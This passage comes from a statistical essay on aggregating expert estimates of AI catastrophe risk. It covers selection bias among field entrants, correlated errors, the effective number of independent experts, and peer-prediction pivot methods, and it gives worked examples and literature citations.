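The averages differ by 0.59 in log-odds and the two values of λ (1.755 and 1.159) differ by 0.60, so rσ is about 1. Subtracting 1.755 from the first average again gives about 6%, and the analyst doesn't need to know r or σ separately. This method fails if the funder prefers worried applicants, or if working in the field makes people more worried.

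*What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (2022) gives a more general result for linear models in which each person reveals only one of several outcomes. An analyst can estimate the underlying relationships as accurately as they like if they have enough data, know which outcome each person revealed, and know the rule by which people choose what to reveal. In AI safety, the rule is the least certain of these three inputs.

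### Using total error where private spread belongs

An analyst who can't survey people before they enter the field might use forecasting records instead. Suppose the errors in the experts' log-odds on questions with known answers have a standard deviation of 2. The analyst uses this as σ, subtracts 3.51 from the entrants' average of −0.99, and concludes that the population's average is about 1%.

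But those errors include the shared part, c, which is the same for everyone. If ρ is 0.75, then 3 of the total variance of 4 is shared and 1 is private, so σ is 1 and the correct answer is the earlier 6%. By using the total, the analyst has treated c as if it could differ between people.

The confusion is natural because "how wrong experts usually are" sounds like a measure of noise. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, worked out the difference for financial analysts who forecast a company's earnings. Each analyst combines public information, which all of them have, with a private signal. The expected squared error of an individual forecast, V, is then the sum of two parts:

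V = C + D

C (τ² in the notation used here) is the uncertainty all the analysts share because their public information is imprecise, and D (σ²) is the expected variance among their forecasts. The spread among forecasts for one company therefore reflects only D, the private part, while past errors reflect both.

Since σ² is V(1 − ρ), using the total standard deviation makes the correction too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). This factor is 2 in the example and more than 3 when ρ is 0.9. The error is largest in fields whose members have the most in common, where selection biases the average least. An analyst using old questions can avoid this error by measuring each forecast's distance from the group's average on that question, not from the truth. Barron and colleagues assume that whatever any two analysts both know, all of them know. They call this assumption strong, and it fails when parts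 of a field have read different things.

### How much uncertainty remains

With the right σ, the corrected average is 6%, but θ could still be far from it. In the example, τ is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. If c is normal with mean zero, it lies within 3.39 units of zero 95% of the time, so the range for θ runs from about 0.2% to 66%. The uncorrected 27% is well inside this range.

A standard error calculated from the survey leaves all of this out. With 100 respondents it is 0.04, which gives a 95% range of 5.6% to 6.5%. Uncertainty about the inputs widens this range, but not by nearly enough. If σ could be between 0.7 and 1.3, the corrected average could be between 3.6% and 10%.

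Election polls have the same problem. Pollsters compute the margin of error from sampling imprecision alone, according to *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), which proposes a "total margin of error" that also allows for bias from people who don't respond. Combining polls often doesn't remove this bias. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) explains that polling organisations have similar trouble reaching certain groups of voters, so their polls tend to miss in the same direction. Pollsters can at least see from past elections how large these shared errors can be.

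For catastrophe estimates, the range depends heavily on the ρ that the analyst assumes. The table holds the total standard deviation at 2, the entrants' average at 27%, and the share who enter at 10%.

| Error correlation ρ | Private σ | Corrected average | 95% range from shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.1% | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.0% | 0.2% to 33% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 6.0% | 0.2% to 66% |
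| 0.9 | 0.63 | 11% | 0.3% to 83% |

Ignoring shared error gives the first row, which has the largest correction and no remaining uncertainty. As ρ rises, selection bias shrinks and the error that nobody can remove grows. The upper end of the range rises from 33% to 83%, but the lower end hardly changes because the corrected average rises as the range widens.

The ranges depend on σ, the share who entered and the entry rule being exactly right, and on a τ taken from other questions. They also depend on c being as likely to be negative as positive, which is false if the field exists because its danger looked worst among many. If it looked worst of twenty, and the dangers' benchmarks vary as much as their shared errors, the expected c is 1.32τ and the centre of the range falls from 6% to about 0.6%.

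Finally, the ranges don't include the analyst's prior beliefs about θ. Suppose the analyst started with a best guess of 1% and a standard deviation of 2. Combining that with the corrected average, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives 2.8% and a range of 0.2% to 27%. A critic who starts with a low estimate and an insider who starts with a high one can therefore make the same correction and still disagree.

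Treating the spread among experts as a measure of total uncertainty would be the opposite mistake. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that the uncertainty in economic forecasts equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that affect all of them. How well disagreement approximates uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead the forecast is. Catastrophe estimates cover decades in a field that changes every few months, so disagreement is probably a poor measure of their uncertainty. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), disagreement can even fall while uncertainty rises, because forecasters whose common information has gone stale fall back on the same long-run average.

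### What the number of entrants reveals

An analyst who knows the entry threshold and σ can find the shared part without asking anyone for an estimate. The share who enter determines α, and rearranging its definition gives

θ + c = t − σα

Suppose people join the field if their estimate is above 19%, or −1.47 in log-odds, and σ is 1. If a tenth of them join, α is 1.28, so the centre of the population is −1.47 − 1.28 = −2.75, or 6%. The same share would join if θ were 6% and c were zero, or if θ were 1% and c were 1.85. θ and c affect the field's size and everyone's estimates only through their sum, so no combination of survey answers and headcounts can separate the two.

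The entrants' average then serves as a check. If a tenth of the population enters, that average should be 0.47σ above the threshold, which puts it at 27% here. If a survey finds 40% instead, at least one assumption is wrong. σ may be 2.2, which would put the population's centre at 1.3% rather than 6%. Or people may have become more worried after they joined, and the calculation from the headcount would still hold for the time when they chose to join.

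### When the entrants know something

The correction treats a high private component in entrants' estimates as noise to remove. But if entrants are worried because of what they have seen, that component is evidence about θ.

Suppose twenty researchers all start at 5%, which is the right estimate given what they have read. An experiment gives an alarming result 30% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 10% of the time otherwise. An alarming result moves a researcher from 5% to 13.6%, while a reassuring one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three of the twenty join the field, and each says 13.6%. The correct estimate for someone who knows everything the twenty know depends on why the three are worried and what the others have seen.

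| Why the three are more worried | What the other seventeen have seen | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They are gloomier by temperament | The same as the three | 5% |
| All three saw the same alarming result | Nothing | 13.6% |
| Each saw a separate alarming result | Nothing | 59% |
| Each saw a separate alarming result | Each saw a separate reassuring result | 1.9% |

A survey of the field gives the same three answers in every row. Correcting for selection recovers the average opinion of all twenty people, which is 5% or 6% in every row and correct only in the first. In the second row, the correction moves the field's average further from the right answer. In the last two, neither average is close, because independent results should be added together, and averaging instead divides each one by the number of people.

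The correction should subtract the whole selection bias, including the part that comes from information. If half of σ² is information and half is noise, then half of the entrants' excess is information. But keeping that half would leave out any reassuring results that the people who stayed out have seen.

### Counting the people who stayed out

An assessor must count seventeen people who never answered the survey to reach the 1.9% in the last row, which is possible if the assessor knows the entry rule. If every researcher runs one experiment and joins exactly when the result is alarming, then the seventeen who are absent all got reassuring results. If six had joined instead of three, the survey's average would still have been 13.6%, but the correct estimate would have been 53%.

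*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) analyses this kind of inference in a model where people act one after another and each sees only some of the earlier actions. When the chance of being seen depends on the action, the visible people are a biased sample, so copying them is a mistake. But a missing action is also evidence, because not seeing what someone did raises the probability that they took an action that is rarely visible. In the simplest case, only one of two actions is ever visible, so every absence means that the person took the other. Zhao proves that people who know how visibility depends on the action can correct for it and eventually choose as well as if they knew the truth, as long as absences and sightings together reveal enough about recent actions.

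A similar correction works for anonymous reports. Suppose forty researchers each run an experiment, and they publish 80% of alarming results but only 20% of reassuring ones. A reader finds eight alarming reports and six reassuring ones, so 57% of the published results are alarming. Dividing each count by its chance of publication gives ten alarming results and thirty reassuring ones, so 25% of all the results are alarming. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If researchers never published reassuring results, the reader could still find how many there were by subtracting the ten alarming results from the forty experiments. Zhao notes that the method works only if everyone who took the same action had the same chance of being seen. If well-known laboratories published more of their alarming results than others did, the reader couldn't tell whether there were many alarming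 results or a few well-publicised ones.

Counts alone can sometimes provide most of the information. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) compares a Bayesian who uses both the number of surviving messages and their content with simpler agents who use only one of these. To learn the truth, the Bayesian needs as many starting messages as the better of the simpler agents. In the example with twenty researchers, only the number who joined is informative, because every entrant gives the same answer.

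This correction depends on knowing why a researcher is absent from the field. In *Biased Social Learning*, Herrera and Hörner study a setting where people can see when someone invests but not when someone declines to, so if they see no investment, someone may have declined or nobody may have had the chance. Likewise, a researcher outside AI safety may have seen a reassuring result or may never have looked. If only ten of the twenty researchers had run the experiment, three alarming results and seven reassuring ones would support 20%, not 1.9%.

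Even a small mistake about the rule can also prevent learning. Zhao shows that for any size of mistake, however small, there are cases where people never learn reliably but would have done so with the correct rule. This happens when people treat an absence as proof of one action although it occasionally follows the other. Not every small mistake has this effect. But many people stay out of AI safety for reasons such as family or salary, so an assessor who read each absence as a reassuring result would go badly wrong.

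### Whether to discount the field's worry

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for discounting. They argue that belief in AI's power to change the world draws people into AI research, and that a high estimate of catastrophe may draw people into forecasting. They also deny that the worried forecasters know anything special. They examined the reasons participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their estimates and concluded that these were the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. If that is right, the entrants' deviation is mostly noise, and subtracting it loses little information.

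They add that track records can't show whether someone overestimates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a standard logarithmic score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one would score better. The penalty for calling an event impossible is also unlimited if the event then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of their range. That incentive applies to all forecasters, and the "echo chamber" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in AI safety applies to everyone in that field. Both are therefore reasons to think that c is positive, but not to subtract more for selection, because subtracting σλ doesn't change c.

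The same tournament provides more evidence for discounting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to do so for biological and nuclear risks. Someone who has seen a model evade its tests has learned little about nuclear weapons, so a general outlook explains this pattern better than private knowledge of AI. This evidence isn't conclusive, since participants might know something about how well governments handle any danger, or expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

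One reason not to discount a field's average is that people who choose to speak on a subject often know more about it. Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and colleagues (2018), in *Making a Wiser Crowd*, let some participants choose which questions to answer and required others to answer questions they hadn't chosen. Crowds made up of volunteered answers were more accurate, and a correction that treated volunteering as pure bias would have lost that advantage. However, those participants chose questions because they thought they knew the answers, while people may join AI safety because of how likely they think catastrophe is, and that kind of selection skews an average.

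The best way to settle the matter for a particular group is to find out what its members know. AI Impacts recommends this for differences between groups' forecasts of human-level AI, because a gap that bias doesn't explain suggests that one group has extra information worth investigating. Once entrants publish what they have seen, outsiders' estimates should move towards theirs, but a gap caused by temperament would stay. When the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks, the gap between them closed by only about 8%, so unshared facts probably explained little of it. A discount therefore seems the sensible default for most of the field's worry. It shouldn't apply to a researcher who can describe an experiment that nobody else has seen, because an assessor can weigh the result directly, along with the chance that similar experiments elsewhere came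 out the other way.

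## What averaging many correlated estimates achieves

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, and the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 people. The larger survey's average would be almost seven times as precise if every respondent's error were independent. But adding respondents reduces only the errors that differ between people. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, expect averaging across a group to cancel uncorrelated errors but not systematic biases.

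### How many independent experts a crowd is worth

Leave selection aside for now, so that the private parts average zero. Each of n experts gives an estimate x_i = θ + c + e_i. All n estimates contain the same c, so their average contains all of it. The private parts partly cancel, and the variance of their average is σ²/n. If V = τ² + σ² is the error variance of a single estimate, then

error variance of the average = τ² + σ²/n = V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

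The average of m independent estimates, each with variance V, has an error variance of V/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 experts | 59 experts | 2,778 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.97 | 10 |
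| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.97 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit them with the formula for m and note that it is essentially equivalent to a formula Robin Hogarth published in 1978, when he asked how many experts are worth consulting. Hogarth's version gives the correlation between a group's average judgment and the truth.

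With V = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the typical error is 2 units of log-odds for one expert, 1.43 for the average of 59, and 1.41 for the average of 2,778. Adding 2,719 people barely reduces the error. The surveys' standard errors, which leave out c, would be only 0.18 and 0.03.

Averaging also gets close to the limit quickly. Reaching 90% of it takes 9σ²/τ² experts, which is nine if ρ is 0.5 and 81 if ρ is 0.1. A survey of thousands is therefore useful for learning how opinion varies across a profession or differs between subgroups, but a few dozen answers are usually enough for the average.

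Real experts' errors are not all equally correlated. If the errors have equal variances, the formula still holds exactly for a simple average, with the mean correlation over all pairs in place of ρ. Other ways of combining opinions may have no exact answer. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) gives exact equivalents in some cases and only upper and lower limits in others.

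### Correlations measured in other fields

Economic forecasting gives an idea of how large ρ can be. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, compared four leading US econometric models' forecasts of gross national product growth between 1971 and 1982, made one to four quarters ahead. The 48 correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 and averaged 0.90. At that average correlation, four models are worth about 1.08 independent ones.

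The accuracy of the forecasts is consistent with this. According to the paper's figures, averaging all four models gave a mean squared error 4% to 11% lower than that of the typical single model, depending on the quantity and how far ahead the forecast was. Averaging four equally accurate models with independent errors would have lowered it by 75%.

Some of that correlation comes from shared bad luck, such as an unexpected oil shock, so the correlation of errors relative to θ must be lower than 0.90, though it is hard to say by how much.

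Human experts on the same panel seem to be less correlated. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts in all, who gave probability distributions for 586 quantities with known true values. He found the percentile at which each true value fell in each expert's distribution, then correlated these percentiles between experts. The mean correlation was 0.39, at which even a huge panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent experts.

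Averages did even worse in these panels than that correlation suggests. The average of the experts' middle estimates was only slightly more accurate than a randomly chosen expert's. Cooke attributes this to errors with very fat tails, where some forecasts miss by several orders of magnitude and larger misses keep turning up as the sample grows. The variance formula is then a poor guide, because a few extreme answers dominate the average. On the log-odds scale, this is mainly a risk when people answer 0% or 100%, and reporting the median avoids it. Cooke's advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds", which is hard to follow for AI catastrophe because nobody has a track record on that question.

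Other published correlations need careful interpretation. Broomell and Budescu cite values of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and a mean of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. We can't use the *Time* figure as ρ in the formula because it is a correlation between the forecasts themselves. Forecasters who were right every year would correlate perfectly without making any errors.

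If ρ for AI catastrophe were 0.39, averaging the 59 summit attendees' estimates would be as informative as averaging those of 2.5 independent experts. If it were 0.9, the equivalent would be 1.1 experts. The true value may lie outside this range, but it would have to be below about 0.08 for the 59 to be equivalent to even ten independent experts, which I find unlikely given that they attend the same meetings and read the same memos.

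### Different arguments can share a premise

Finding experts who rely on different arguments may not lower ρ much if those arguments are themselves correlated. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues, plus personal noise, and find that the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the cues.

For catastrophe estimates, the cues might be ten equally important arguments. Each misleads its readers by some amount, and these errors correlate at 0.5 because the arguments share premises, such as that capable AI systems will pursue goals of their own. One expert relies on five of the arguments and another on the remaining five. If a single argument's error has a variance of 1, the average of five has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6, and the covariance between the two experts' errors is 0.5. Their errors therefore correlate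 at 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, even though the experts share no arguments. If the arguments' errors were independent, the correlation would be zero.

Personal noise lowers the correlation between estimates, from 0.83 to 0.42 if it contributes as much variance to each estimate as the arguments do. Reaching the limit then takes more people, and the error from the arguments doesn't change, so this kind of independence doesn't make the experts any better.

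### A second group with its own errors

A few people whose errors have different sources can give a more accurate average than a large crowd whose errors share a source. In a group whose shared error has variance τ² = 1 and whose private errors each have variance σ² = 1, the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.5. If two such groups have independent shared errors, an average of n estimates, half from each group, has an error variance of τ²/2 + σ²/n.

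| People asked | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 from one group | 1.001 |
| 1 from each group | 1.000 |
| 10 from each group | 0.55 |
| 500 from each group | 0.501 |

When ρ is at least 0.5, the average of two estimates from different groups is at least as accurate as the average of a thousand from one group. This is because the error left after averaging the two is no larger than the error that averaging within one group can't remove.

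Pooling everyone's answers would lose most of this advantage if the groups differ in size. With a thousand people from the first group and ten from the second, the pooled average has an error variance of 0.98. Averaging within each group first, then weighting the two averages equally, reduces it to 0.53. Clemen and Winkler similarly suggest treating economic forecasters as interchangeable only within types, such as econometric models or human judgment.

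The second group can help even if it is less accurate than the first. With many people in each group, averaging the two equally improves on the first alone as long as the variance of the second group's shared error is less than three times that of the first. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result from Hogarth, that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is more valuable than adding those with the best individual records. One person can add some variety by approaching a problem in several ways, but adding other people provides more. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study in which experts assessed correlations, found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than having the same expert use extra methods.

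In theory, an analyst could use the same data to calculate better weights than equal ones. When Clemen and Winkler tried this with the four econometric models, the high correlations produced large negative weights. In one extreme case, with weights calculated from only five earlier forecasts, the weighted combination was −9.0%, although the models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5% and the actual figure was 6.8%. Over the whole test, the mean squared error of a simple average was about 18% lower than that of their basic weighting method. Experts have no track record of forecasting AI catastrophe from which to calculate weights, so equal weights for groups seem the safer choice.

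All this depends on the groups' errors being independent, and people with different job titles may still make the same mistakes. *Intuitions about combining opinions* (2006) uses the term "bracketing" for cases where two judges' estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The average of the two estimates then has a smaller absolute error than the judges' average absolute error. If both estimates fall on the same side, the two errors are equal. Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so averaging the two groups' forecasts gave no such reduction in error.

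The sceptics and the concerned participants in the eight-week collaboration are a more promising pair. Their final medians were 0.12% and 20%, and the midpoint on the log-odds scale is 1.7%. If the benchmark θ lies between the two medians, the midpoint is off by at most 2.7 log-odds units, whereas the wrong group's median could be off by as much as 5.3. This benefit is modest for such different groups, and it would disappear if θ were above 20% or below 0.12%. The organisers also recruited people because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't show that their errors are independent.

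### Correlation in a selected crowd

Selection changes whether correlation does harm. When the crowd consists of entrants, their private parts average σλ instead of zero, and a larger crowd doesn't reduce that. If the crowd is large enough for σ²/n to be negligible, its average misses θ by c + σλ. Assume that c is zero on average and that the share of people who enter is fixed, so that λ is fixed too. Then

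mean squared error = τ² + σ²λ² = V[ρ + (1 − ρ)λ²]

A perfect correction for selection removes σλ and leaves a mean squared error of ρV.

The table shows the typical error, meaning the square root of the mean squared error, for V = 4.

| Error correlation ρ | Uncorrected, a tenth enter | Uncorrected, half enter | Perfectly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.51 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.81 | 1.41 |
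| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

More correlation makes the uncorrected average more accurate if a tenth of people enter, and less accurate if half do. The effect reverses at λ = 1, when about 38% of people enter. More correlation always makes a perfectly corrected average less accurate.

A higher ρ turns private error into shared error while each expert's total error stays the same. Shared error passes into the average at its full size, but the effect of private error depends on how selective the field is, because the average entrant lies λ standard deviations above the population mean. A very selective field amplifies private errors, so replacing some of them with shared error makes the average more accurate. In a field that most people would join, private errors largely cancel, so the same replacement makes the average less accurate. It also does so after a perfect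 correction for selection, which removes the effect of private errors completely.

Raising ρ changes the kind of error in the average as well as its size. Suppose the benchmark is 5% and only the most worried tenth join the field. If ρ is 0, the field's average is 64% every time, and anyone who knows σ and λ can work back to 5%. If ρ is 0.9, the average is typically 14%, but a shared error of ordinary size can move it anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and no calculation from the survey can correct for that error.

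Even a partial correction for selection bias can make correlation harmful. If an analyst removes a fraction k of the bias, (1 − k)λ replaces λ in the formula. When a tenth enter, correlation becomes harmful once the analyst removes more than 43% of the bias.

Weak selection has the same effect. If the correlation between people's motivation to join and their estimate is r, correlation among estimates improves the uncorrected average only when rλ > 1. With r = 0.5, a field would have to take fewer than about 6% of eligible people to meet that condition. People join AI safety for many reasons besides their estimates, so I suspect correlation among estimates usually makes the average worse, even when nobody corrects for selection.

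The comparison holds V fixed, but reading can change V in practice. An excellent article might reduce private error without adding shared error, which would improve every average in the table. A persuasive but mistaken article might give all its readers the same new error without changing how much they differ, which would make every average worse. The formula therefore doesn't show that everyone in a selective field should read the same things.

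### Do numbers count when opinions depend on each other?

Philosophers have discussed correlated experts in terms of evidence instead of variance. In a 2001 paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. He argued that once we know what the guru believes, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many there are.

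Bayes' rule shows why. Given that the guru accepts a claim, a follower's agreement adds

ln[P(follower accepts | claim true)/P(follower accepts | claim false)]

to the log-odds of the claim, where both probabilities also take the guru's acceptance as given. A blind follower accepts either way, so both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero. A thousand blind followers add a thousand zeros.

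David Coady and Jennifer Lackey replied that someone can depend on an expert and still think critically. Suppose a follower would accept the expert's claim 95% of the time if it is true but only 70% if it is false, because they sometimes notice a mistake. One follower's agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. If ten such followers notice mistakes independently and all agree, the odds are multiplied by about 21, enough to raise the claim's probability from 5% to 53%.

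The reply is correct but compatible with Goldman's reasoning, because a critical follower's two probabilities differ. For large groups, it matters more whether the followers' checks fail together. If all ten followers use the same check and always get the same result, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.36 only once, raising the claim's probability from 5% to 6.7%.

Condorcet's original jury theorem, which describes when a majority of a large group is likely to be right, assumes that voters' errors are independent once we fix the correct answer. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann object that common causes, such as the same misleading evidence, can affect all the voters. Votes are more plausibly independent once we fix these common causes too. But voters may then do well on some problems and badly on others.

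For instance, suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four problems out of five, and 40% of the time on the fifth, where the evidence is misleading. One voter is right 64% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group is almost always right on the first four problems and almost always wrong on the fifth. Adding voters therefore raises accuracy only to about 80%, much as adding experts raises the effective number of independent experts only to 1/ρ.

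### Experts who have each checked the argument

Many experts on AI risk have looked for mistakes in the main argument for catastrophe themselves and accepted it. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on which mistakes they could have found.

Say that the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of having an ordinary flaw, and a 20% chance of having a flaw that nobody with the field's training would notice. Each expert who checks the argument has a 30% chance of finding an ordinary flaw, independently of the others, and nobody rejects a sound argument. If n experts check it and all accept it, then

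P(sound) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.2)

One acceptance raises the probability from 50% to 55%, and ten raise it to 71%. A thousand would still leave it at 71%, because the only flaw still possible is one that checks of this kind can't find. Someone who treated every check as independent would reach 88% after ten acceptances and near certainty after a hundred.

Ten people with different training would be much more useful. If each had a 30% chance of finding the flaw that people in the field can't see, and all ten accepted the argument too, the probability that the argument is sound would rise from 71% to 97%. If one of them found a real flaw, it wouldn't matter how many people had accepted the argument before.

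Selection can remove even the value of the first ten checks. If everyone who finds a flaw in the argument leaves the field or never joins it, all the field's members accept the argument whether or not it is sound. In Goldman's terms, each member's acceptance then adds no more evidence than a blind follower's, even though the members checked the argument carefully.

### When nobody knows how much the experts share

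Averaging is a safe way to reduce noise, but it wastes information if each expert has seen separate evidence. An analyst who has only the estimates often can't tell how much of the evidence is shared.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) calculate how well averaging is guaranteed to do when the analyst doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert's information adds less than the last. Their benchmark is how much someone who knew everything the experts know would improve on the starting estimate. With seven experts, trusting one at random guarantees 14% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 25%, and no method that uses only the estimates can guarantee more than 27%.

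These are worst-case figures for forecasts of a numerical quantity, and typical results could be much better. An analyst who also knows the starting estimate can guarantee 31% by moving the average further away from it. But how far to move it depends on how much the experts' signals overlap. In one of the paper's examples, the best choice is to leave the average unchanged if the signals are identical and to move it a long way if they are independent.

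Not knowing the starting estimate can be even worse when experts are estimating probabilities. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) study experts who share a starting probability and each receive a separate signal. An analyst who knows the starting probability can combine the experts' forecasts perfectly, but when there are many experts, an analyst who doesn't know it has no method that is sure to do appreciably better than always saying 50%.

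The earlier example of three researchers who all say 13.6% shows how this can happen. They had started at 5%, so their separate alarming results together supported 59%. Had they started at 40%, the same answers would mean that each had seen something reassuring, and their combined evidence would support 0.9%. The worst case requires the analyst to have no idea where the experts started. This is rare, but experts on AI catastrophe seldom report what they believed before they read anything about it.

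## Separating shared from private information by asking experts to predict each other

A survey that asks experts only for their own estimates reveals the sum θ + c but not its parts. To help separate them, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) proposes asking each respondent for their own best forecast and for a peer prediction, which is a guess at the average forecast of all the others. Experts who know which arguments everyone has read will expect their colleagues to rely on them, so the gap between the two answers helps indicate how much the average depends on arguments they have all read.

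### A shared signal and a private one

In the model of Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, all experts see the same shared signal s, and each also sees a private signal t_i. For catastrophe estimates, s is the log-odds that the common evidence would suggest on its own, including whatever starting estimate everyone had, and t_i is what expert i's own evidence would suggest. Both are imperfect readings of θ. The expert's estimate, called x_i until now, is a weighted average of the two:

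f_i = (1 − w)s + w·t_i

The weight w depends on how much evidence each signal contains. If the shared signal is worth three observations and a private signal is worth two, w is 2/5, or 0.4.

A weight of 60% on s is right for one expert but too high for the group. A hundred experts have 200 private observations and three shared ones, so someone who had seen them all would give s a weight of 3/203, or about 1.5%. The experts' average still gives s a weight of 60%, and adding another thousand experts doesn't change that, because each of them gives it the same weight.

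In a large crowd whose private signals have independent errors, those signals average θ. The experts' average, f, is then (1 − w)s + wθ, and subtracting θ gives the shared error:

c = (1 − w)(s − θ)

The private part, e_i, is w(t_i − θ). If experts weigh their evidence correctly, the model implies that the error correlation ρ equals 1 − w, so ρ is 0.6 when w is 0.4.

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives the same formula for crowds in which only a proportion p of people have private signals, but with pw in place of w, which makes the shared error larger. Removing the people who know only the shared signal reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, even if everyone left is an expert.

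### How peer predictions reveal the excess

Expert i can't see the other experts' private signals, but knows that they are readings of θ. The expert's best guess at θ is f_i, so that is also the best guess at the average of those signals. The peer prediction is therefore

g_i = (1 − w)s + w·f_i

Averaging over the experts gives g = (1 − w)s + wf, which is closer to s than f is. Subtracting it from f leaves

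f − g = (1 − w)(f − s)

Since f − s = w(θ − s), the difference f − g equals w(1 − w)(θ − s), which is −wc. Dividing by w gives −c, so adding the result to f removes the shared error:

full pivot = f + (f − g)/w = θ

Suppose the benchmark θ is −3, or 4.7%, and the shared evidence suggests −1.5, or 18%. With w = 0.4, the experts' average is −2.1, or 10.9%, and their average peer prediction is −1.74, or 14.9%. The average minus the prediction is −0.36. Dividing that by 0.4 gives −0.9, and adding −0.9 to −2.1 recovers the benchmark, −3.

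The experts don't have to notice flaws in the shared evidence. If a flawed article has raised everyone's estimate, they only need to know that everyone has read it and to have private evidence without the flaw.

An analyst seldom knows w, so Palley and Soll also proposed a minimal pivot, 2f − g, which adds f − g to f once and would equal the full pivot if w were 1. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposed adding f − g twice, which gives 3f − 2g. The example shows how much of the shared error each method leaves.

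| Estimate | Log-odds | Probability | Shared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, f | −2.10 | 10.9% | 0.90 |
| Minimal pivot, 2f − g | −2.46 | 7.9% | 0.54 |
| Neutral pivot, 3f − 2g | −2.82 | 5.6% | 0.18 |
| Full pivot, f + (f − g)/w | −3.00 | 4.7% | 0 |

Adding k(f − g) to the plain mean leaves an error of (1 − kw)c. If k is 2 or less, 1 − kw stays between −1 and 1 for every possible w, so the result can't be further from θ than the plain mean is. With a larger k it can be, if w is close to 1. Rilling chose k = 2 because it is the largest step that is safe in a large crowd whatever the value of w. He calculates that if p and w are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the neutral pivot beats the minimal one 94% of the time but still corrects too little 85% of the time.

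### Coins, calories and trivia

Rilling tested the methods on data from twelve experiments. In the coin experiments, everyone saw the same flips of a biased coin, and some or all of them also saw extra flips. They then estimated how often the coin would land heads. In other experiments, people estimated the calories in photographed food, priced groceries, predicted basketball games or answered trivia questions. The table gives the root mean squared error for half the experiments. Its last column shows what multiple of f − g should have been added, calculated afterwards from the true answers.

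| Task | Plain mean | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Best multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Coins, only some have private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Coins, some all see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Calories | 419 | 399 | 382 | 5.7 |
| Trivia, set with the smallest errors | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 | 3.5 |
| Trivia, set with the largest errors | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 5.7 |

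The neutral pivot beat the plain mean in all twelve experiments, although in two the difference could have been due to chance. Its gains ranged from under 1% for one round of basketball games to about 30% for coins. The best multiple was above 2 in nine experiments and above 5 in six. If the model described the calorie task exactly, a best multiple of 5.7 would mean that w was about 0.18 and that people relied mostly on things everyone knew. The neutral pivot did poorly in crowds of about five, because sampling error in f and g has too much influence in groups that small.

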